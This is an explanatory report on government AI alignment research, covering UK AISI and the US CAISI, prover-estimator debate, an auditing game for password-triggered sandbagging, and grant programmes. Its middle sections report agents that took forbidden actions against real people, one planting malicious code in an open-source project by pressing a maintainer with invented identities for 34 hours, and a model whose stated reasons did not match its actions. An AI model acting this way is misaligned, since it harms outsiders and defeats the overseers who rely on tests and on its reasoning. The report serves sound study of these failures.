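# Can governments do useful alignment research, and would regulating their AI work make it worse?

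## What would count as alignment research by a government?

AI alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on testing whether they do. Much of it happens at the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and some at universities and non-profits. Several governments have also taken it up since 2023. They employ their own researchers, pay outsiders to work on the problem, and test companies' models, sometimes before release. People who follow the field disagree about whether this adds much to what companies would do anyway, and about how it would change if legislatures imposed binding rules on governments' own AI work.

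### The public bodies

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, a change that the trade association techUK (2025) said strengthened its focus on security risks. Its staff test leading models before and after release, advise ministers and allied governments, and conduct and fund research into remedies. AISI's *About* page says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government". It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the Prime Minister broke up that department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, and AISI's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it there.

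Its American counterpart is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though the news site FedScoop found its main role largely unchanged. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* noted that the order kept the existing legal definition. For simplicity, this report calls the centre CAISI throughout.

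NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists CAISI's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and checking foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It does not list alignment. But NIST announced targeted research as well as testing when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the centre examine unreleased models, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

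AISI lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute (also abbreviated CAISI) among the backers of its grants programme. Australia's AI Safety Institute, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, backs the same programme. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and research institutes.

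### Alignment research and its neighbours

Researchers use the word "alignment" in several ways, not all of them compatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, in which an AI is aligned if its goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's frontier systems have, if they have any. So in practice researchers study behaviour and use a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

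A loose definition of alignment research would let a government apply the label to nearly any AI project. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception of alignment as task reliability, in which an AI is aligned if it does what its users want. Under that conception, an engineer who makes a model better at finishing coding jobs is doing alignment research.

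*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a more useful distinction between mainstream AI research and alignment research. Mainstream researchers show what a system can do and try to raise its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot do, even if a user is hostile, the conditions are unfamiliar, or the system itself tries to do it, and they have to put a limit on the worst case. An assistant that handles 999 of every 1,000 requests correctly is a good product, but it has an alignment problem if it sabotages the remaining one.

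The difference also affects how anyone can judge a government's record. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) contrasts such "crisp" tasks, where experts agree on what success looks like, with "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks, because researchers must infer how a system will behave from indirect evidence such as behavioural tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. A public institute may therefore do this work well without a rising benchmark score to show for it.

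Evaluation means testing a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves, without necessarily changing it. For example, AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes a set of 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the system must smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. A high score shows that a system could do these things, but not whether it would try or how anyone would stop it.

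Alignment researchers also run tests, but often to find out whether a remedy works. AISI's alignment team describes a design in which a red team, a group playing the adversary, deliberately trains misaligned goals into a model, using any data and methods within a limit on computing power. Researchers who do not know what the red team did then apply an alignment method to the model, and the test measures how much bad behaviour remains. Another design, "sandwiching", pairs a person with a model and checks whether the two together can match someone with greater expertise. The team warns that sandwiching may hide the failures that matter, because alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee.

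Security work deals with people who attack or misuse AI systems, while alignment research deals with danger from the systems themselves. AISI assigns misuse to its safeguards team, and the danger of developers losing control of their systems to its control and alignment teams. It worked with other parts of government to write a set of criminal requests, including one for help embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing, and had a model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This test is security work because the danger comes from the person making the request. The two categories overlap, since a model that helps an embezzler is also departing from its developer's intentions, but the distinction is workable for most projects.

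Control, which means monitoring and restricting a system that might be misaligned, counts as alignment research. According to its *Our priority research areas* page, AISI accepts grant projects on either of two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

Some government work deliberately makes models more capable. UK AISI has a team that builds software agents and fine-tunes models to get the best possible performance out of them, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities underestimates the danger. In its 2025 agenda, the institute claimed the best result then known on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. This is capabilities research done for evaluation, and calling it alignment research would stretch the term.

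A test that reveals deception but offers no remedy is harder to classify. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Those tests were meant to measure hacking ability, and reporting cheating does not by itself make any model more honest. But nobody can tell whether a remedy for cheating works without a way to detect cheating, and AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* page includes tests of models that may try to deceive their testers in AISI's alignment agenda. That seems right, because the definition at the start includes finding out whether systems do what people intend, and a system that cheats does not. A test of how well a model could deceive if told to is only evaluation.

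### How a state can take part

The most direct way for a government to do alignment research is to have its own employees do it. UK AISI's alignment team starts from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and treats gaps in the evidence for them as research problems. It sketched a safety case for "debate", a method that trains AI systems on a game that honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims: that training taught the systems to play well, that the game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well, that their behaviour stays similar after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

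UK AISI then looks for specialists to solve the problem, often people such as complexity theorists who have never worked on alignment, and pays them to do it. It funds this research mainly through the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million and occasionally more. AISI said in February 2026 that the programme would support 60 projects. The money is only partly public, since the backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as well as several governments and philanthropic funds.

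A state can also give researchers computing power, secret information and pre-release access to models. UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the intelligence community to study how criminals or hostile states might use AI, and these partners know things about real attackers that a company or a university may not. As a result, some of the work stays secret. UK AISI's published agenda lists dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that could also serve misuse, among its risk areas but omits the details of that work. Pre-release access means a company lets outsiders test a model before it comes out. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as companies whose unreleased models CAISI examines. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary.

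### What "regulating government AI work" can mean

Someone who warns that regulation would damage government alignment research may have any of several things in mind, and the answer depends on which.

Some rules govern how public bodies use AI. They might specify what a benefits office must check before a model sorts its claims, or which products a ministry may buy. These rules apply to a research institute only when its staff buy or use AI tools. Government use of AI and government research on it are easy to confuse in Britain, where one ministry is now responsible for both the civil service's adoption of AI and the institute that studies AI's dangers.

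Other rules govern the research by setting which questions a public laboratory must pursue, which experiments need permission, and what its staff may publish. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write an AI centre at NIST into law and list the activities it "shall carry out". Trump's order on vocabulary is also such a rule, even if it seems trivial, because it constrains what CAISI's researchers write in official documents.

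Rules for companies can also affect government researchers. A law that puts duties on anyone who trains or modifies a powerful model could apply to a government team that fine-tunes one for a test, unless the law has a research exemption, which frees research from some or all of those duties. Rules can also help government researchers by requiring companies to give government testers access to their models, so that an institute no longer depends on the companies' goodwill.

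### The dispute

Doubts about government involvement are older than the institutes. In an online forum discussion of an article on AI by Henry Kissinger, around 2018, one participant claimed to be "above average in preferring to have AI safety work done within corporations/nonprofits". Another asked whether there is an AI risk where the technologies that make it worse would sell, while the ones that reduce it would fail for lack of coordination or capital. "If the answer is yes, you need either the government or philanthropy." This is a good argument for money from outside the market, but it doesn't show that the money has to come from a state. The discussion also produced a rough compromise, that government attention could turn out well if someone able to tell useful research from useless research controlled a decent pool of grants.

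Critics today make three claims. One is that government work lags, meaning that government researchers know or can do things later than companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, writes in *The government has no business in AI*, "Government cannot keep pace with innovative, cutting-edge tech companies." It argues that the state would have to compete with the richest companies in the world for scarce engineers and chips, and that the state has a poor record with software. But CEI is arguing against the commentator Ezra Klein's proposal for a publicly developed AI model to compete with commercial ones. An institute that tests other people's models needs far fewer chips than one that builds its own, though it still needs the engineers.

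Another claim is that regulation would restrict the work further, though it is harder to find anyone who argues this about alignment research in particular. CEI comes closest. It complains that politicians load public projects with requirements unrelated to their purpose, such as union labour or American-made equipment in a government data centre. That complaint is about conditions attached to public money, and it would take a separate argument to show that rules on the safety or secrecy of research would restrict the work.

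The remaining claim is that companies and governments already pay enough attention to AI, so further state effort adds little. It appeals to people in the effective altruism movement, who choose causes partly by how neglected they are. A stronger version holds that public spending can do harm by crowding out private work, either displacing it or raising its cost by bidding up salaries. Attention has grown. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the speed of change since July was "unbelievable", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But attention to AI in general is a poor measure of work on alignment, and UK AISI thinks the gap between what models can do and the means of making them safe is growing fast.

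### When is the work useful?

All three claims depend on what "useful" means, and a government can produce a lot of competent research that makes no difference. A reasonable test is whether the result is new, somebody acts on it, and it would not otherwise have appeared as soon or as openly.

"New" has to mean new to people outside the company concerned. Otherwise, a public institute would get no credit for publishing what a developer had kept to itself. The people who act may be developers who fix a fault, officials who change a policy, or other researchers who build on a theorem. Including those researchers gives theoretical work a fair chance. The last part is the hardest to apply because it depends on what would have happened without the government, which nobody can observe. It also matters most for the claim about attention, since a result that a company would have published a month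 later saves only a month. Outsiders can seldom check any of these conditions for secret findings.

A letter from UK AISI to Burnham, also from November 2026, shows how the test works. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter is advice rather than experimental work. It does well on action, because Burnham quoted it to the committee, had the institute publish it, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Its novelty is doubtful, because it offers a judgement that its writers call highly uncertain. It is also unclear whether Burnham would have heard the same warning without the letter. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* credits his conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies, who, unlike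 the institute's staff, have products to sell.

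## What have government researchers found themselves?

UK AISI's theorems and experiments are easier to judge by this test than its advice to ministers, because outsiders can check them. Its most ambitious alignment research is on debate, the training method it sketched a safety case for.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its judge

Developers train models partly by having people judge answers and rewarding the model for the answers those people approve. This method stops working when the judge has much less knowledge than the model. A reviewer who cannot follow a long program cannot tell good code from code that only looks good, and will end up rewarding both.

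In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, who later became UK AISI's chief scientist, and two colleagues proposed debate as a way around this. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole answer, because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a question the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software, in which one system writes a large change to a program and the other looks for faults in it. The second system claims that a function returns the wrong value, the first traces the function step by step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a code library is in use. A person can check that quickly without reading the program.

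A dishonest debater can make an argument too tangled for anyone to check. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A debater who wants to pass the number off as prime can split the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to challenge one range, will probably pick one that contains no factor, and then faces the same trick on a smaller scale. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose spontaneously in earlier debate experiments. A 2024 fix required debaters to write out their whole argument in advance, which gives up most of what makes debate efficient.

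Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two debaters different jobs. The prover, whom they call Alice, answers the question and argues for her answer. The estimator, Bob, never has to find a flaw. He only says how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the closer Bob's figure is to her answer.
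2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A fixed rule combines Bob's new figures into a probability for the question above. If this differs from the figure he gave before, and Alice named the direction of the error correctly, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If she named the wrong direction, she loses it.
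5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two of them repeat the process on it for higher stakes.
6. At the last level a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's figure was from that judgement.

For example, Bob might put 90% on a claim, and Alice might say that is too high. If the probabilities he gives the subclaims imply only 60% for the claim, Alice gains 0.3 points on average, multiplied by the stakes for that round.

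The trick with the prime number fails under these rules. Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can say so and give each range a one-in-ten chance of being the one. His figures for the ranges then fit his view that the number is not prime, so Alice cannot catch him in an inconsistency. She has to pick a range where his figure is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. The range she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's figure is off by only a tenth, and by about a hundredth if she splits the range again.

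An honest Alice can still win against a Bob who lies. Bob must either keep lying until the human judge contradicts him or change his story before then, which makes his figures inconsistent. The stakes rise each round so that Alice's gain when either happens outweighs all her earlier losses.

The theorem assumes that an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim that could come up in her argument, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ times ε, where ρ (rho) is the measure of stability. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. Mathematical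 proofs tend to be more fragile because they fail if any one subclaim fails, and an argument of that kind with ten subclaims has a ρ of 10.

Under these assumptions, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the debate. Whatever strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits her payoff to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly. This limit does not depend on stability. Bob can still defeat unstable arguments that are false, but he can also defeat some that are true.

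A companion theorem sets demanding conditions for training to produce an Alice who is right at least 95% of the time. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, each assumption can fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. Bob may also need far more computing power than Alice if she uses many subclaims, because the bound on his effort includes a factor of 64 for two subclaims per level and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

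The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given the others) when it needed the chance of each subclaim separately. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed the error, then joined as co-authors of the July 2026 revision. This was a good outcome for publicly funded theory, because the institute had made the proof available for specialists to scrutinize.

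### From a theorem to a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out how a developer could use such a result. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman system for AI research and ask how the company could show that the system will not sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. One copy of the system answers the staff's questions but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The staff then reset the data centre. Debate training continues throughout, and the company uses the paper only if it survives several separate debates about whether it is true.

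The theorem would support one of the four claims in that safety case, that the game rewards correct answers. It gives little support to the claim that training has taught the systems to play well. A model could avoid trying certain strategies during training so that they are never reinforced, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out reliably. They also worry that human judges make systematic mistakes, which a debater would learn to exploit. In their diagram of the argument, the box for evidence that real research questions are stable is empty. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case for a system's alignment this way.

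The experimental evidence is also limited. Debate has helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters could see information the judges could not, such as a text. It has not reliably helped when the debaters lacked this advantage. The case that matters for alignment is one where the debaters are more capable than the judge rather than better informed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases borrow the name and basic idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but leave out much of the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers tend to write one after development to justify release. This seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, which covers continued training during use and appeared before anyone had a system of the kind it describes.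 But the sketch starts from a single danger, sabotage of research, and works backwards, whereas an engineer would first ask what else could go wrong.

The debate research is novel, though so far only other researchers have acted on it, including the three who repaired the proof. Google might well have published something similar without the government, because the other two researchers behind the first version, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, worked at Google DeepMind and had already written the 2024 repair with Irving. Irving himself used to think that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take" and writes that company safety teams settle into a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink. He has worked in both companies and government, but he was about to start an independent research organisation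 when he wrote this, so he is not neutral. The safety-case sketch seems more likely to have needed a public institute, because it mainly lists what developers cannot yet show.

### Models that hide what they can do

Many companies' safety plans depend on tests of dangerous abilities, which are reliable only if the model tries its best. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could be given weaker safeguards than it needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether examiners could detect sandbagging. Ten of the 13 researchers worked at UK AISI, two at the non-profit FAR.AI and one at Anthropic.

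The researchers split into two teams. A red team of three or four people fine-tuned five versions of an openly available model from Meta. Two of the versions sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities on some tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password, and three did not. To mislead the examiners, the red team could also give any of the five models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In an earlier auditing game, which partly inspired this one, the red team could not build innocent decoys. Decoys are an important addition because, without them, an examiner could catch every sandbagging model just by suspecting all models.

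The blue team did badly. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could question the models and look at signals inside them, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

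Reading transcripts and changing the prompts mostly misled the team, because the decoys looked suspicious and one of the real sandbaggers did not. Probes, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests. But they also raised false alarms about the harmless habits, and the team could not tell how far to trust the probes.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The researchers restored every sandbagging model's full ability by training it on a single correct example from the test in question. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before testing them, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

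That advice is practical and easy to follow where somebody can write a correct answer. It may not carry over to a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly, which may make it easier to undo. Training on examples from a different test did not help, so an examiner needs a correct example of the same task on which the model is hiding its ability. All the tests in the game had clear right answers. The game also had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

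This result is more useful than the work on debate. It is new, it leads to a specific recommendation for developers, and the institute released the models so that others could try to do better. A company could have run the same game, and Anthropic contributed to this one, but a developer has less reason than a public examiner to publicise how easily a model could fool an examiner.

### Agents on the live internet

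UK AISI's most widely reported result came from an accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated company networks where it measures how well AI agents can hack. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. The agents in those runs used either Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity users, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

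| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 decided that it could get into the simulated network by planting malicious code in a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. It kept this up for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

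The table shows unsanctioned action in about 21% of Mythos 5's runs and about 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but these rates don't reliably rank the models. As The Hacker News points out, UK AISI did not present the figures as a comparison and has not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long campaign.

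The set-up also makes it hard to draw conclusions about ordinary use. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went outside the task's scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

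The runs show that a frontier model can deceive strangers over many hours in pursuit of a goal without anyone asking it to. They don't measure how often the model would do this for customers who use it with its filters on. They also show a weakness in the institute's oversight. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through the anonymity network Tor. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough.

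### Why the model did it

The incident report did not establish whether the agent had just been confused. An agent that really believes it is in a simulation may have poor judgement, but that is a different problem from an agent that knows it is hurting somebody. UK AISI spent the next three months on this question, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published the results in October 2026 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

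They rebuilt the situation as a simulation so that no outsider was at risk. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), they gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done and either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. They then edited the summary to say, in various ways, that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If confusion had caused the attacks, this should have reduced them, but Mythos 5 attacked as often as before.

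The model's stated reasons did not match its behaviour. It frequently answered that an attack would harm real people and then attacked anyway. When its reasoning did address whether the people were real, it often concluded, for bad reasons, that they were part of the simulation. It never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. This seems to me the most telling finding, since honest errors should go in both directions.

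Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from several companies, though less often. They conclude that people who test AI should not excuse what an agent does after it remarks that "this is only a simulation", because the remark may be a rationalisation. This also matters for monitoring, since many proposed safeguards rely on reading a model's reasoning to learn what it is doing.

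This investigation also shows how a government institute and a company can divide the work. UK AISI ran the original test, found the behaviour, disclosed it and built the simulations. Anthropic had trained the model and, as AISI (2026) notes, carried out an independent analysis. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari (2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point and that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every replay started when the agent was already close to attacking, so the 83% is not a rate for the whole exercise. But the replays compare the models more fairly than the July counts do, since each model faced a similar situation.

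The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The reason could be better training, or that newer models are more likely to notice when they are being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only under test has not improved. Someone who read only the company's analysis would not know that the question was open.

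The July result and its follow-up meet the test of usefulness better than anything else UK AISI has published on alignment. The institute tightened its own controls on internet access and began building live monitoring, and Anthropic studied a failure in its own model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The company might therefore have found the same thing alone, but the public would have depended on it to disclose the finding.

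### What developers credit, and what other states have found

Much of what government testers find never becomes a paper. They report it to the developer, who may mention it in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

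Such credits are decent evidence that a developer took the findings seriously, but weaker evidence about CAISI, because a company chooses what goes into its own card and may have left out findings that CAISI passed on. UK AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's figures, so it ought to find more. And a vulnerability in a model's defences against misuse is a security finding rather than an alignment one.

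CAISI has relevant expertise. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research on OpenAI's models and was one of Irving's two co-authors on the original debate proposal. Transformer's sources say the centre still tests frontier models and does research. But it has stopped publishing, so outsiders cannot tell what alignment results, if any, it has produced.

Some of China's state-backed laboratories, by contrast, train their own models and can test a remedy directly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes one attempt. Its researchers further trained an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using separate models to score its answers for safety, values and factual accuracy. They reported an average improvement of about 46% over the original model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability. Debate still lacks a comparable figure. But the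 laboratory evaluated its own model, and a benchmark of answers to risky questions is weak evidence of how an agent would behave over 34 hours with a difficult goal.

### Is this alignment research or only testing?

A sceptic could accept all these results but object that government researchers mostly find faults and leave others to fix them. The two questions UK AISI sets its grant applicants are a fair standard for judging the research on this point, since answering either one requires a remedy.

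Five UK AISI publications report the results on debate, sandbagging and the July incident. The debate theorem and the safety-case sketch are entirely about a remedy. The sandbagging study mainly tests detectors, but it ends with a remedy that worked on every sandbagging model in the game. The incident report and the October investigation diagnose a failure and advise other testers, but neither offers a way to make Mythos 5 behave better. So two of the five publications are about remedies, or three if the sandbagging study is included. These are some of the institute's strongest alignment results, and the share would almost certainly be lower across all its work, including the tests that end up in system cards.

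The objection is therefore right about the balance of the work, but the diagnosis is more useful than the objection implies. Before October, a developer could have responded to the July incident by telling its agents more clearly who was real. The replications suggest that this would have failed with Mythos 5, which gives others a reason not to rely on it.

One reason the balance leans towards testing is that the institute's work depends on how far along a risk is, as Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI*. Where developers already have defences, as they do against misuse for biological weapons, the institute can try to break them. When it began to study control, no developer had any defences, so its researchers had to simulate some and attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind. Irving does not claim that the institute's research caused this, but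 government researchers were working on the remedy before companies used it.

The institute is further from having the tools it would need for alignment proper. Only Anthropic can retrain Mythos 5, and Irving accepts that research requiring full-scale training, or complete access to the internals of the best models, is easiest to do within a company. Theory needs neither, which is why debate suited a government team, but it depends on a few specialists who can leave. Irving left in 2026 for family reasons, speaking warmly of the institute, and founded the non-profit Resolution with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, both from the alignment team. Two of the four researchers who wrote the safety-case sketch are among Resolution's founders, and it lists debate among the areas it wants to pursue.

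## What has public money for outside researchers achieved?

A government institute that loses its theorists can still fund theorists elsewhere. Most of the people who might help with alignment will never join a civil service, but a mathematician can take a grant without leaving her university. Britain has two sizeable programmes that fund outside researchers. UK AISI set up the Alignment Project, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, runs Safeguarded AI.

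### How UK AISI chose 60 projects

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). This was small for a government but large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the sum at about $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the whole previous year.

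AISI wanted people from outside alignment research, so it arranged its list of open problems by academic discipline and advised readers to skip to their own discipline. The list ran roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, plus cloud computing and advice from the alignment team. Companies could also apply, but instead of a grant they might receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business.

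According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), selection had two stages. Researchers at the institute first judged short expressions of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capacity, and a proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted applicant then spent about three weeks improving the proposal with an institute researcher, called a research sponsor. Sponsors had no part in the final assessment, since people tend to favour proposals they helped to write. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions.

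UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so less than 7.5% of applications succeeded. It made nearly all the rejections at the first stage, which was scheduled to take one week, according to the timetable in its *How to apply*. It announced its final decisions in February 2026, three months later than planned.

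Finding money may have caused part of the delay. Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. New backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, then added £12 million, nearly enough to cover the low end of that shortfall. This brought the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. But 41 shortlisted projects still received no funding, so lack of money was probably not the only reason they missed out.

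### What the grants pay for

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system called Scientist AI. Language models learn from text in which facts, opinions and lies can look similar. LawZero wants its system to track where a statement came from and how far to trust it, so that it can learn that somebody made a claim without treating the claim as true. The design has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should leave it with fewer hidden aims.

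This division of labour resembles prover-estimator debate, where a second system also assesses the first one's claims. But readable messages may be a weaker safeguard than they seem. UK AISI found in October that the reasons Mythos 5 gave often did not match what it did. Two components could likewise exchange sensible messages that have little to do with how either reaches its conclusions, and LawZero would need to show that its training prevents this.

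Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape what self-interested people do. For example, an auctioneer who doesn't know how much each bidder values a painting can charge the winner the second-highest bid. Nobody then gains by bidding below what they think the painting is worth. An AI developer has a similar problem when a system has information the developer lacks. The developer wants rules under which the system does best by being honest.

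The economists are also studying memory. A developer can make an AI system forget, which no employer can do to an employee, and this may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour. But a developer who wipes a system's memory also has to consider what the system can write down elsewhere, as the agents' public messages in the July incident suggest.

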